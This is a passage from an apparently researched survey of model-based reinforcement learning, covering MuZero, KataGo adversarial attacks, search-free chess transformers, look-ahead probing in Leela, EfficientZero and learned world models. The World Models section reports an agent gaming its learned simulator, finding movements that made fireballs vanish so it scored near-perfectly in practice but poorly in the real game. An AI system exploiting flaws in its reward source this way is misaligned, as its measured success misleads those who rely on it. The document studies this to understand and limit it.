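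Random rollouts are a harsh test because they feed g many unlikely actions in a row, which the complete MuZero never does. The results show that the model can't replace a simulator in general, but they don't measure how much its errors hurt MuZero's normal search.

The value network has a similar weakness. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy network. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, expanding each of the five possible actions once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network. Since the simulator made no mistakes, the value network must have misjudged states that the program would rarely visit. Without the real simulator as a control, a tester could have blamed the learned model.

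### Search far longer than in training

A longer search reaches deeper states and tries less likely moves, so it exposes both kinds of error. Hamrick and colleagues trained their agents with 10 to 50 simulations per move in every task except Go, then tested those agents with up to 625. The median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal search. Scores improved slightly in Sokoban and in Acrobot, a control task, but fell in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man. They didn't run this test in Go, where DeepMind's MuZero had gained as much from longer searches as AlphaZero had.

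They also put the real simulator into the trained agents' search, which was needed to explain why longer searches had helped DeepMind's MuZero so little in Atari. At 25, 125 and 625 simulations, the median gain over the normal search was only about 2 percentage points, so even a perfect model would have added little in most of these tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain may be unfair, because the simulator contains information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

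Guei and colleagues extended the searches to thousands of simulations. In Go and Gomoku, more simulations kept improving play, although the models had trained with only 16 simulations per move. Scores in Pong stayed near perfect. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

One explanation for the good results is that MCTS averages values. Suppose the correct value of four positions below a move is 0.4, and the network gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The individual estimates are wrong by 0.2 on average, but their mean is exactly 0.4. In Go, the error of an average over 15 or 30 predicted positions was much smaller than the error of a single one. Averaging helps less when the errors go in the same direction. If the network had given all four positions 0.6, the average would still be wrong by 0.2. The errors in Pong tended to be of this kind,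 but they stayed small enough not to affect play.

Guei and colleagues describe this as planning that corrects the model's errors. Their mathematical argument assumes the point in question, that the average error shrinks as the search grows, and they base this assumption on their own measurements. Those measurements compare the network's values for predicted hidden states with the values it computes from the real board. If the network misjudges both in the same way, the measured error is zero.

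### Decode the hidden states

A decoder is an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a board or screen. Guei and colleagues trained a decoder alongside each of their MuZero models and compared its output with the real game.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few predicted moves and blurry after 20. Even when the model predicted a whole game from its first position, the decoded boards followed the real game closely. In the Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones for only about five steps, which is how far ahead the model was trained to predict. After that, paddles, ghosts and scores blurred or disappeared.

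Decoding can also show the positions inside a search. In a Gomoku search tree, legal positions decoded into clear boards, while positions after an illegal move, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, came out blurred. In one branch, the search continued after Black had won and gave White five in a row as well, but the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. The model had therefore learned, at least in this position, that the first player to complete a row wins, but it did not clearly represent the results of illegal moves.

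Decoding can overstate or understate what a model has learned. A clear decoded picture of the board doesn't prove that an ordinary MuZero model stores the board, because these models were trained partly to reproduce it. The extra task hardly changed how well the programs played, and Hamrick and colleagues likewise found that predicting observations made the model slightly more accurate without changing its overall behaviour. But the hidden states may contain more of the board than they would have without that task. Ju and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of ladders by training a decoder on a network with frozen weights.

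An object missing from the decoder's image doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks it. The Breakout decoder failed to draw the ball even from a hidden state computed directly from the real screen, yet the program scored 359 points. It could hardly have done that without tracking the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the decoder's error.

de Vries and colleagues found some structure without any decoder. When they plotted the hidden states of an ordinary MuZero agent for every position and velocity in Mountain Car, the grid of real states was still largely recognizable, though stretched and bent. States that the car could easily move between lay close together, even when their positions and velocities made them neighbours of very different states in the original grid.

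### Learned rules or a better representation

These results could mean that MuZero has learned the rules of its games, but He and colleagues suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies, while the policy network keeps the search close to familiar moves. If so, running g several times is useful largely because it gives the network more computation and a richer training task.

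An experiment by Hamrick and colleagues partly supports the second reading. They scored versions of MuZero on a scale from 0 for random play to 100 for the full program. A version that searched only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7. The median rose to 68.5 when the full search was used to produce training targets, to 66.7 when it was used to choose moves in training games, and to 90.3 when it was used for both. Searching during the final test as well added only the last 10 points or so. Search trees two moves deep were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, so training may not need a model that is accurate many moves ahead.

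But those searches ran in the learned model and produced better policies, so the model's predictions must have been useful in themselves. The evidence that the model learned the rules is stronger in Go and Gomoku, where play improved with searches hundreds of times longer than in training and the boards decoded from the model followed whole games. Board-game models probably learn what the rules imply for sensible play and are unreliable outside it. Models of Atari and control tasks seem to be accurate over a smaller range.

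The studies can't settle whether a learned model has captured the rules of a game or only the usual moves, because they ran the hardest test and the best models on different tasks. The hardest test is free search, which He and colleagues tried in three single-player tasks but in no board game. Comparing free search with the learned model to free search with the exact rules in 9×9 Go would show which of the two the model has captured.

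### Exact rules with a faulty evaluation

Most of these tests start from states that the program reaches in ordinary play, so they can miss faults that appear only in states an opponent sets up on purpose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attempt to find such faults in KataGo. KataGo uses the exact rules in its search, so any fault must come from its learned networks or from the way the search uses them.

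The attackers trained an adversary program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The scoring rules counted the adversary's stranded stones as alive, so KataGo lost its territory. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

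The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3 percent of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one simulation. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at this setting. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

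In games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before its ring of stones was captured. Such rings were evidently too rare in the games its networks had learned from. More search helped because KataGo found the capture sooner, though not reliably enough.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method by studying its games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. Other people have used the method against several other leading programs.

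From December 2022, KataGo's self-play included a small share of games that started from ring positions, at first 0.08 percent. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its games against a newer network that used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of its games when the network used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others.

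| Defence | New attack's wins | KataGo-style program's visits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ring positions in self-play, network from May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network instead of a convolutional one | 78% | 65,536 |

The alternating training produced a defender that beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the final adversary could still exploit it. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but 4 percent at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder for an opponent with limited resources but did not remove the weakness.

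Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from its own self-play to about the level of top human players, and it had the same weakness as KataGo's convolutional networks. This rules out an explanation KataGo's developer had suggested, that these networks fail on large rings because convolution leads them to judge whether a group is alive from local patterns. Tseng's team now suspects that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn how to handle a ring. KataGo's recent move to transformers is therefore unlikely to solve the problem on its own, although the team doesn't rule out that a much deeper network would.

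An adversary also beat a KataGo network from December 2023 without using rings. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting the network to give away two stones where the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped the network from recapturing. KataGo's search applied that rule exactly, and one of the network's inputs marked the moves it forbade, but the network still hadn't learned how much the rule would hurt its position here.

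Defending against any one known attack took little computation, but in the alternating training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose developing ways to find attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a varied population of opponents.

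## Removing the search and playing from the network alone

MuZero and KataGo choose moves by searching, but each contains a policy network that can rank moves without search. A raw network is a program that always plays the top-ranked move. The policy network is trained to predict the move the search will choose, so the raw network's strength shows how much of the search's skill the policy network has learned.

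### What a raw network loses

In AlphaGo Zero's final tournament, Silver and colleagues gave every program five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo and its raw network 3,055, a gap of 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the raw network's expected score against the full program is

1/(1 + 10^(2130/400)) = 1/(1 + 10^5.325) ≈ 1/211,000

or about one win in 200,000 games. Nobody played that many games. The ratings combine results among programs of very different strengths, and the formula may not hold for such an extreme difference, but the raw network would clearly lose almost every time.

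Yet the same raw network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan needed a tree search, rollouts and 176 GPUs to reach its rating of 3,144. The raw network was rated 89 points lower, so its expected score against AlphaGo Fan would be about 37 percent.

Both results make sense because the search uses the network. When the network improves, the search improves too, and the network alone is again weaker than the search. Anthony, Tian and Barber saw the same thing in their Hex experiments.

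Long games also magnify small differences in move quality. If a raw network plays as well as the search on 98 percent of its turns and makes a losing mistake on the other 2 percent, it avoids every mistake in only 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, of 100-turn games. A network can therefore predict the search's moves very well and still be a much weaker player.

A raw network can be enough to beat weaker opponents. The 2016 AlphaGo paper reports that the policy network improved by self-play won 85 percent of its games against Pachi without searching, although Pachi searched before every move. In Atari, the loss from removing the search is small. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still performed well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing from the policy network alone. They concluded that by the end of training the policy had internalized the benefits of the search.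 One likely reason the loss is smaller than in Go is that most Atari games have no opponent looking for mistakes to punish.

### Exchanging search for training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at 0 Elo and measure how far each network fell short. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points.

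Jones trained all the networks with 64-node searches, then tested saved 9×9 networks with searches of 1 to 512 nodes to find which combinations of training and search reached the same rating. For a given rating, each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the search computation needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node.

Suppose a program reaches some rating with one unit of training and 225 units of search per move. To reach the same rating, it would need 15 units of search per move with 10 units of training, and only one with 100.

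Using ten times the training compute to cut search compute per move by a factor of 15 saves computation overall only if the program plays enough moves. Let T be the original training compute, s the original search compute per move and n the number of moves the program will ever make. The total is T + ns without the extra training and 10T + ns/15 with it. The second total is smaller when ns, the search compute the program would otherwise use, is more than about 9.6T.

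Jones had expected search to need far less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions that may come up.

The exchange rate comes from a game small enough that the best programs can play it perfectly, so it may not hold in harder games. If it held in Go, replacing a search of 1,600 simulations would take about 500 times as much training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but those games are also small.

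### Distilling Stockfish into a transformer

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from a search that changed throughout training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, instead distilled a finished chess program, Stockfish 16, into a network that plays without search. They made the training data in three steps:

1. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess server, and extracted about 530 million positions.
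2. For every legal move in each position, they ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds and converted its score into a chance of winning. The formula is 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368c)) percent, where c is the score in hundredths of a pawn, so an advantage of one pawn counts as 59 percent.
3. They divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 bins, and labelled each move with the bin that its winning chance fell into.

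This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the label from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict either the value of the position or Stockfish's best move. The first kind solved 77.5 percent of chess puzzles and the second 65.7 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the network that predicted the value of every move. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since a position with 30 legal moves gives 30 move values but only one best move.

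The 270-million-parameter network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions not in the training data. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons: humans often resign lost positions that programs would play on, humans and programs rarely play each other, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

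They also held a tournament among programs with and without search. A program that uses only a value network still looks one move ahead, because it evaluates the position after each legal move. The last column gives the share of 10,000 puzzles that each program solved completely.

| Program | Lookahead | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Search | 2935 | 100.0% |
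| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Search | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | One move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move | 1992 | 82.0% |
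| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, lost 566 Elo points when it played from its policy network without search, and AlphaZero lost 693. AlphaGo Zero lost much more, 2,130 points, but the chess programs' searches used only 400 simulations, so these figures don't show that Go depends more on search than chess does.

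The transformer was rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, which means an expected score of about 8.5 percent against it. Larger networks narrowed the gap slowly, with an increase from 9 million to 136 million parameters adding 234 points and a further doubling adding 40. The puzzle results understate the gap in playing strength. The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, but its tournament rating was 171 points lower.

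Without the search, the program still needed outside code to list the legal moves. Because the network's input was only the current position, code also had to check whether a move would repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The labels gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, however many moves it took, so in an easily won position the program could keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99 percent, the program used Stockfish to confirm the scores and choose one of the moves. The program that earned the 2895 rating therefore still used a search to finish some of its games.

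The network also needed a lot of computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, by Monroe and Chalmers (2024), estimates that the network used 427 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 1.77 billion for one evaluation by AlphaZero's network. The transformer therefore did as much computation per move as AlphaZero would in about 240 simulations. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero used less than twice as much computation as the transformer and played better.

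Monroe and Chalmers built a transformer better suited to the chessboard. Ordinary transformers often give more weight to nearby inputs, but a bishop's most important squares may be at the other end of a diagonal. Their network learns separately how each pair of squares is related. With 243 million parameters and only one evaluation per move, it reached 2347 Elo, 48 points more than the network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation. Checking each legal move with the network's value output raised its rating to 2385. Monroe and Chalmers trained it on 500 million games that an earlier network had played with search, so its strength also came from searches done before training.

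In a few positions, such a network evaluates the game more accurately than a long search. In a losing position against Stockfish, Leela set up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and Chalmers' network put the chance of a draw at 76 percent. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and put its own advantage at seven pawns. It kept predicting a near-certain win for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. A fortress is hard for a search because the stronger side always has another move to try, and none of them makes progress. Monroe and Chalmers picked this example to show their network's strengths, so we can't infer from it how often the network would be right and Stockfish wrong.

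### Unusual positions

A search with the exact rules works from any legal position, but a network trained to imitate the search may work only on positions like those in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed every position from the data in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these and other unfamiliar positions, without using code to exclude illegal moves.

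| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Positions from ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
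| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned how the pieces move well enough to apply the rules in positions it could not have seen. In the puzzles with extra pieces, all its illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their king from attack. The quality of its moves fell more than their legality. Its moves agreed with Stockfish's less often partly because a starting position has many reasonable moves and a puzzle has only one, but the results of whole games also suggest that it played worse. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess, fifth at Chess960, and last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king.

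Against players on Lichess, the network's rating was about the same at Chess960 (1571) as at ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that shuffled starting positions also handicap humans, who rely on memorized openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any position. The network that reached 2895 was far stronger than theirs, so it might adapt better.

Even a small error rate matters when a network replaces the list of legal moves. In tournament games of ordinary chess, 99.92 percent of the network's moves were legal. If the errors are independent, about 3 percent of games would contain an illegal move within the network's first 40 moves. Code that checks the rules would prevent every illegal move with almost no computation.

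### The strongest chess programs still search

Stockfish and Leela both still use search. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small, fast network, and Leela uses MCTS with a large one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives their ratings on 19 April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. The ratings come from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer testing project, and are for games at 40 moves in 15 minutes.

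Ratings from different lists are not comparable, even when the same group publishes them. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 for Chess960 and 3829 for Chess324, both variants with shuffled starting positions. Leela's Chess960 rating is 4080, 13 points behind Stockfish, with a margin of error of 21 points. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 in their own tests.

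Ruoss and colleagues' tournament is a better guide to the value of search, because all the programs in it played each other. Subtracting the transformer's 2895 on Lichess from Stockfish's 3652 on the CCRL list would not give that value.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network playing without search may have learned to recognize good moves from the pattern of pieces, or it may work through future moves internally. If it does the latter, it would have learned some of the search procedure as well as its results.

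Early evidence came from Sokoban, where a wrong push of a box can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reuses the same layers over several steps, without a model of the game or a search. It solved more of the hard levels when it had extra steps of computation before its first move. This suggests planning, but extra computation could also help a network that doesn't plan. In 2025 Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal numbers of a network of this kind to predict where it would later move and push boxes. When they changed those numbers to represent a different plan, they could make the network follow that plan. The intervention is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because a network can contain information that it never uses. However, Sokoban has no opponent, and its levels are much simpler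 than a chess game.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's policy network uses information about the squares of future moves. The test is possible because the network, a transformer with 15 layers, keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it finds the knight move.

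They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. They then used a method called activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly alters the strong network's choice but barely affects the weaker one's.
2. Run the network on the changed position and store its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the stored ones.
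4. Measure how much the log odds of the correct move fall. For a move with probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the destination of the player's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55.

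They also found a part of the network that carries this information back to the first move. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another. Setting just the weight from the second move's destination to the first move's destination to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 percent accurate on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe could not have computed the move by itself.

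These results are good evidence that the network uses information about later moves in some positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that Leela solved. Many of the puzzles began with a sacrifice that the opponent captured at once, and the effects were weaker in the others. The experiments also followed a single line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions.

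A network can also find the right move internally and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the last stage of Leela's policy network to the activations after each earlier layer, to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones selected with almost the same filters. About half of the forgotten solutions ended in checkmate.

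The methods of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the look-ahead appeared to be working. The forgotten moves were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. They don't explain how the network implements the preference, and they ran these causal tests on only one network.

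A very short external search would correct most of these mistakes. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. In 99.4 percent, the search that Leela uses in self-play gave the most visits to the correct move, so the network would have learned to play it if these positions had come up in training. Leela also solves the forgotten puzzles when it plays with its normal search, but it needs more simulations than it would if the policy came from the second-to-last layer.

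## Replacing the simulator as the source of training experience

MuZero's search works without the rules, but the real environment still enforced them and determined the result in every game MuZero learned from. This role is harder to replace with a network than rollouts or lookahead, because without real results the model has nothing to learn the game from.

Real play helps correct the model's overestimates because it produces data about the actions they lead the program to choose. A program that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5 points, and the model's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 6.5. When the program plays that action in the real game, it gets 5 points, and training on that result lowers the estimate.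 Without real play, nothing lowers the estimate, and considering more actions makes the problem worse. With 1,000 such actions, the highest estimate would average about 8.2.

An Atari simulator can supply years of play in a few hours, but a robot learns in real time and can break things. Researchers have therefore tried to have programs learn more from each hour of real experience, learn from previously recorded data alone, or practise in a learned model of the environment.

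### Searching stored games again

The Reanalyze variant of MuZero searches positions from stored games again with the latest network. Suppose the original search of an Atari position gave 30 of its 50 simulations to moving left and 20 to moving right. After more training, a new search gives 10 to left and 40 to right, and the policy network now learns from the new proportions. The screen, the action the program played and the points that followed stay as recorded.

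Schrittwieser and colleagues used fresh searches for 80 percent of the policy updates. They calculated value targets by adding five steps of recorded rewards to a recent network's estimate. Ordinary MuZero uses ten steps and the estimate from the original search. They also drew each stored state twice on average, instead of MuZero's usual 0.1 times, and cut the weight of the value error to a quarter because reusing the same results can lead a network to memorize them. With these changes, the program reached its median of 731 percent with a hundredth of MuZero's usual data, while the best model-free program reached 431 percent with the same amount.

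In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) varied the share of training targets that came from stored games while keeping total computation constant. The median score was 1,332 percent with 2 billion frames, 1,006 percent with 200 million, and 127 percent with 20 million, where 99.5 percent of the targets came from stored games. The 200-million-frame result is higher than the earlier 731 percent mainly because of a better network design and optimizer.

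The drawback of recorded rewards is that an older, weaker policy earned them, so they partly describe how that policy would have continued. When the researchers dropped these rewards from the value target in the 20-million-frame runs and used only the new search's estimate, the median fell from 126.6 to 115.3 percent. The gap is small, but it suggests that real rewards from an outdated policy were still more useful than up-to-date estimates from the model.

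### Learning from two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. MuZero reaches a median of 23 percent of the human score. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which makes three changes to MuZero and raises the median to 109 percent.

- *Matching hidden states.* After each predicted step, training pulls the predicted hidden state towards the one that the representation function computes from the real next screen. Without this change, the median was 34 percent.
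- *Predicting total reward.* In Pong it is hard to say on exactly which frame a player will miss the ball, but easy to say that a player who stands still will miss it soon. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately. Without this, the median was 55 percent.
- *Trusting old rewards less.* The older a stored game is, the fewer of its rewards go into the value target before a new search supplies the rest. Without this, the median was 84 percent.

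The first change constrains the hidden states more than MuZero's loss does. A reward is a single number and is often zero, so two hours of play contain too few informative rewards to train a dynamics function well. The next hidden state gives the function hundreds of numbers to match at every step. A similar penalty had given de Vries and colleagues mixed results on two small control tasks, but Ye and colleagues found theirs important in most of the Atari games. A decoder trained on the frozen networks could roughly reconstruct future screens from EfficientZero's predicted states, but not from those of the version without the penalty.

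*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous movements and raised the Atari median to 129 percent. For old data, the program replaces the recorded rewards entirely with the average value from a new search in the learned model. The paper proves a bound on the error of this average, but the bound grows with the model's errors, so the program still uses recorded rewards early in training and for recent data.

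| Program | Real play per game | Games | Median score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MuZero | 20 billion frames (about 10 years) | 57 | 2,041% |
| Reanalyze, 2019 | 200 million frames (about 925 hours) | 57 | 731% |
| Reanalyze, 2021 | 200 million frames | 57 | 1,006% |
| Reanalyze, 2021 | 20 million frames (about 93 hours) | 57 | 127% |
| MuZero | 400,000 frames (about 2 hours) | 26 | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 frames | 26 | 109% |
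| EfficientZero V2 | 400,000 frames | 26 | 129% |

The medians for 57 games and for 26 games are not directly comparable. They also hide large failures, as MuZero's median did. In Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 100, while the human tester scored 69,571. Programs can also save data without a learned model. BBF, a model-free program, reached a mean of 225 percent on the same benchmark, close to EfficientZero V2's 243, although its median was lower, at 92 percent.

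### Learning only from records

If all the training targets come from stored games, the program needs no contact with the environment during training. Schrittwieser, Hubert and their co-workers called this version MuZero Unplugged. They trained it on public recordings of DQN playing 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. In 44 of the games, it did at least as well as the DQN policy that had produced the recordings. Its median score on the benchmark's own scale was 265 percent, compared with 54 percent for the same network trained to imitate the recorded actions.

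This result is better than one would expect from the argument about overrated actions, since MuZero Unplugged never tests its actions in the game and has no special protection against its model's errors. The amount of data probably explains it, because with 200 million frames and at most 18 possible actions, the recordings are likely to include the outcomes of most actions that a search would favour.

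With less data, the results were uneven. On 1 percent of the recordings, MuZero Unplugged scored −16.2 in Pong, where random play scores about −21 and the maximum is 21. A program designed to keep its value estimates low scored 19.3, but MuZero Unplugged beat it in three of the other four games tested. In a simulated pole-balancing task with only 40 recorded episodes, MuZero Unplugged peaked at about 594 points out of 1,000 during training but ended at 343 because it had overfitted. Stopping training at the peak would have required testing the program in the task itself.

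*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) proposes using the learned model less. Its method looks only one step ahead to estimate whether an action is better than average, and does no tree search. It beat MuZero Unplugged by 43 percent on the large Atari benchmark and reached a given score in 1 hour instead of 17.8. It also stayed stable when the model was inaccurate, as expected if errors can build up over only one step.

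### Practising inside a learned world

MuZero Unplugged still learns from real events, but a program can also train its policy on events generated by a model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

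"World Models" (2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network took those numbers and the player's action, and learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The policy, which had only 1,088 adjustable weights, then trained entirely on the second network's predictions instead of the game itself.

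In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games and made fireballs disappear as they formed in others. Neither trick works in the real game. The learned world's training data had not included such movements, so its predictions for them were wrong, and training rewarded the agent for finding these errors. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent also received the prediction network's hidden state, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the predictions.

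To fix this, they made the learned world less predictable. The second network gives a probability distribution over the next frame, and a temperature τ sets how randomly the program draws from it. A trick that depends on one particular prediction then works in only some games, while dodging works in most.

| Temperature τ | Score in the learned world | Score in the real game |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
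| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so at the two lowest temperatures the agent learned nothing useful despite an almost perfect score in practice. At τ = 0.10 it scored well in practice because the network nearly always produced its most likely future, in which the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. At τ = 1.15 the practice world was harder than the real one, and the agent did better in the real game than in practice. Scores varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556 at that setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could not tell from the learned world which temperature was best, so they tested each agent in the real game.

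### Limiting the exploitation of errors

Random play was enough to explore one room in Doom, but in most games it never reaches the later stages. SimPLe, the program introduced in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), therefore returned to the real game 15 times. Each time it collected about 6,400 new interactions, updated a network that predicts the next screen and the reward, and continued practising on the predicted screens. In total it had about 100,000 real interactions and 15.2 million generated ones.

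Returning to the real game exposes any trick the agent has learned that works only in the model, and the new data correct the model. SimPLe also limits how far errors can build up by restarting practice from a real recorded screen every 50 steps. It adds a value estimate at the end of each run so that the agent still accounts for later rewards. During the model's training, some of the input screens are its own earlier predictions, which prepares it to work with imperfect ones.

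SimPLe's median human-normalized score on Atari 100k was only 14 percent. It initially needed far less data than Rainbow, a strong model-free program. But after other researchers tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, SimPLe and Rainbow each did better in 13 of the 26 games. Training in a generated world had therefore saved little or no data compared with a well-tuned model-free program.

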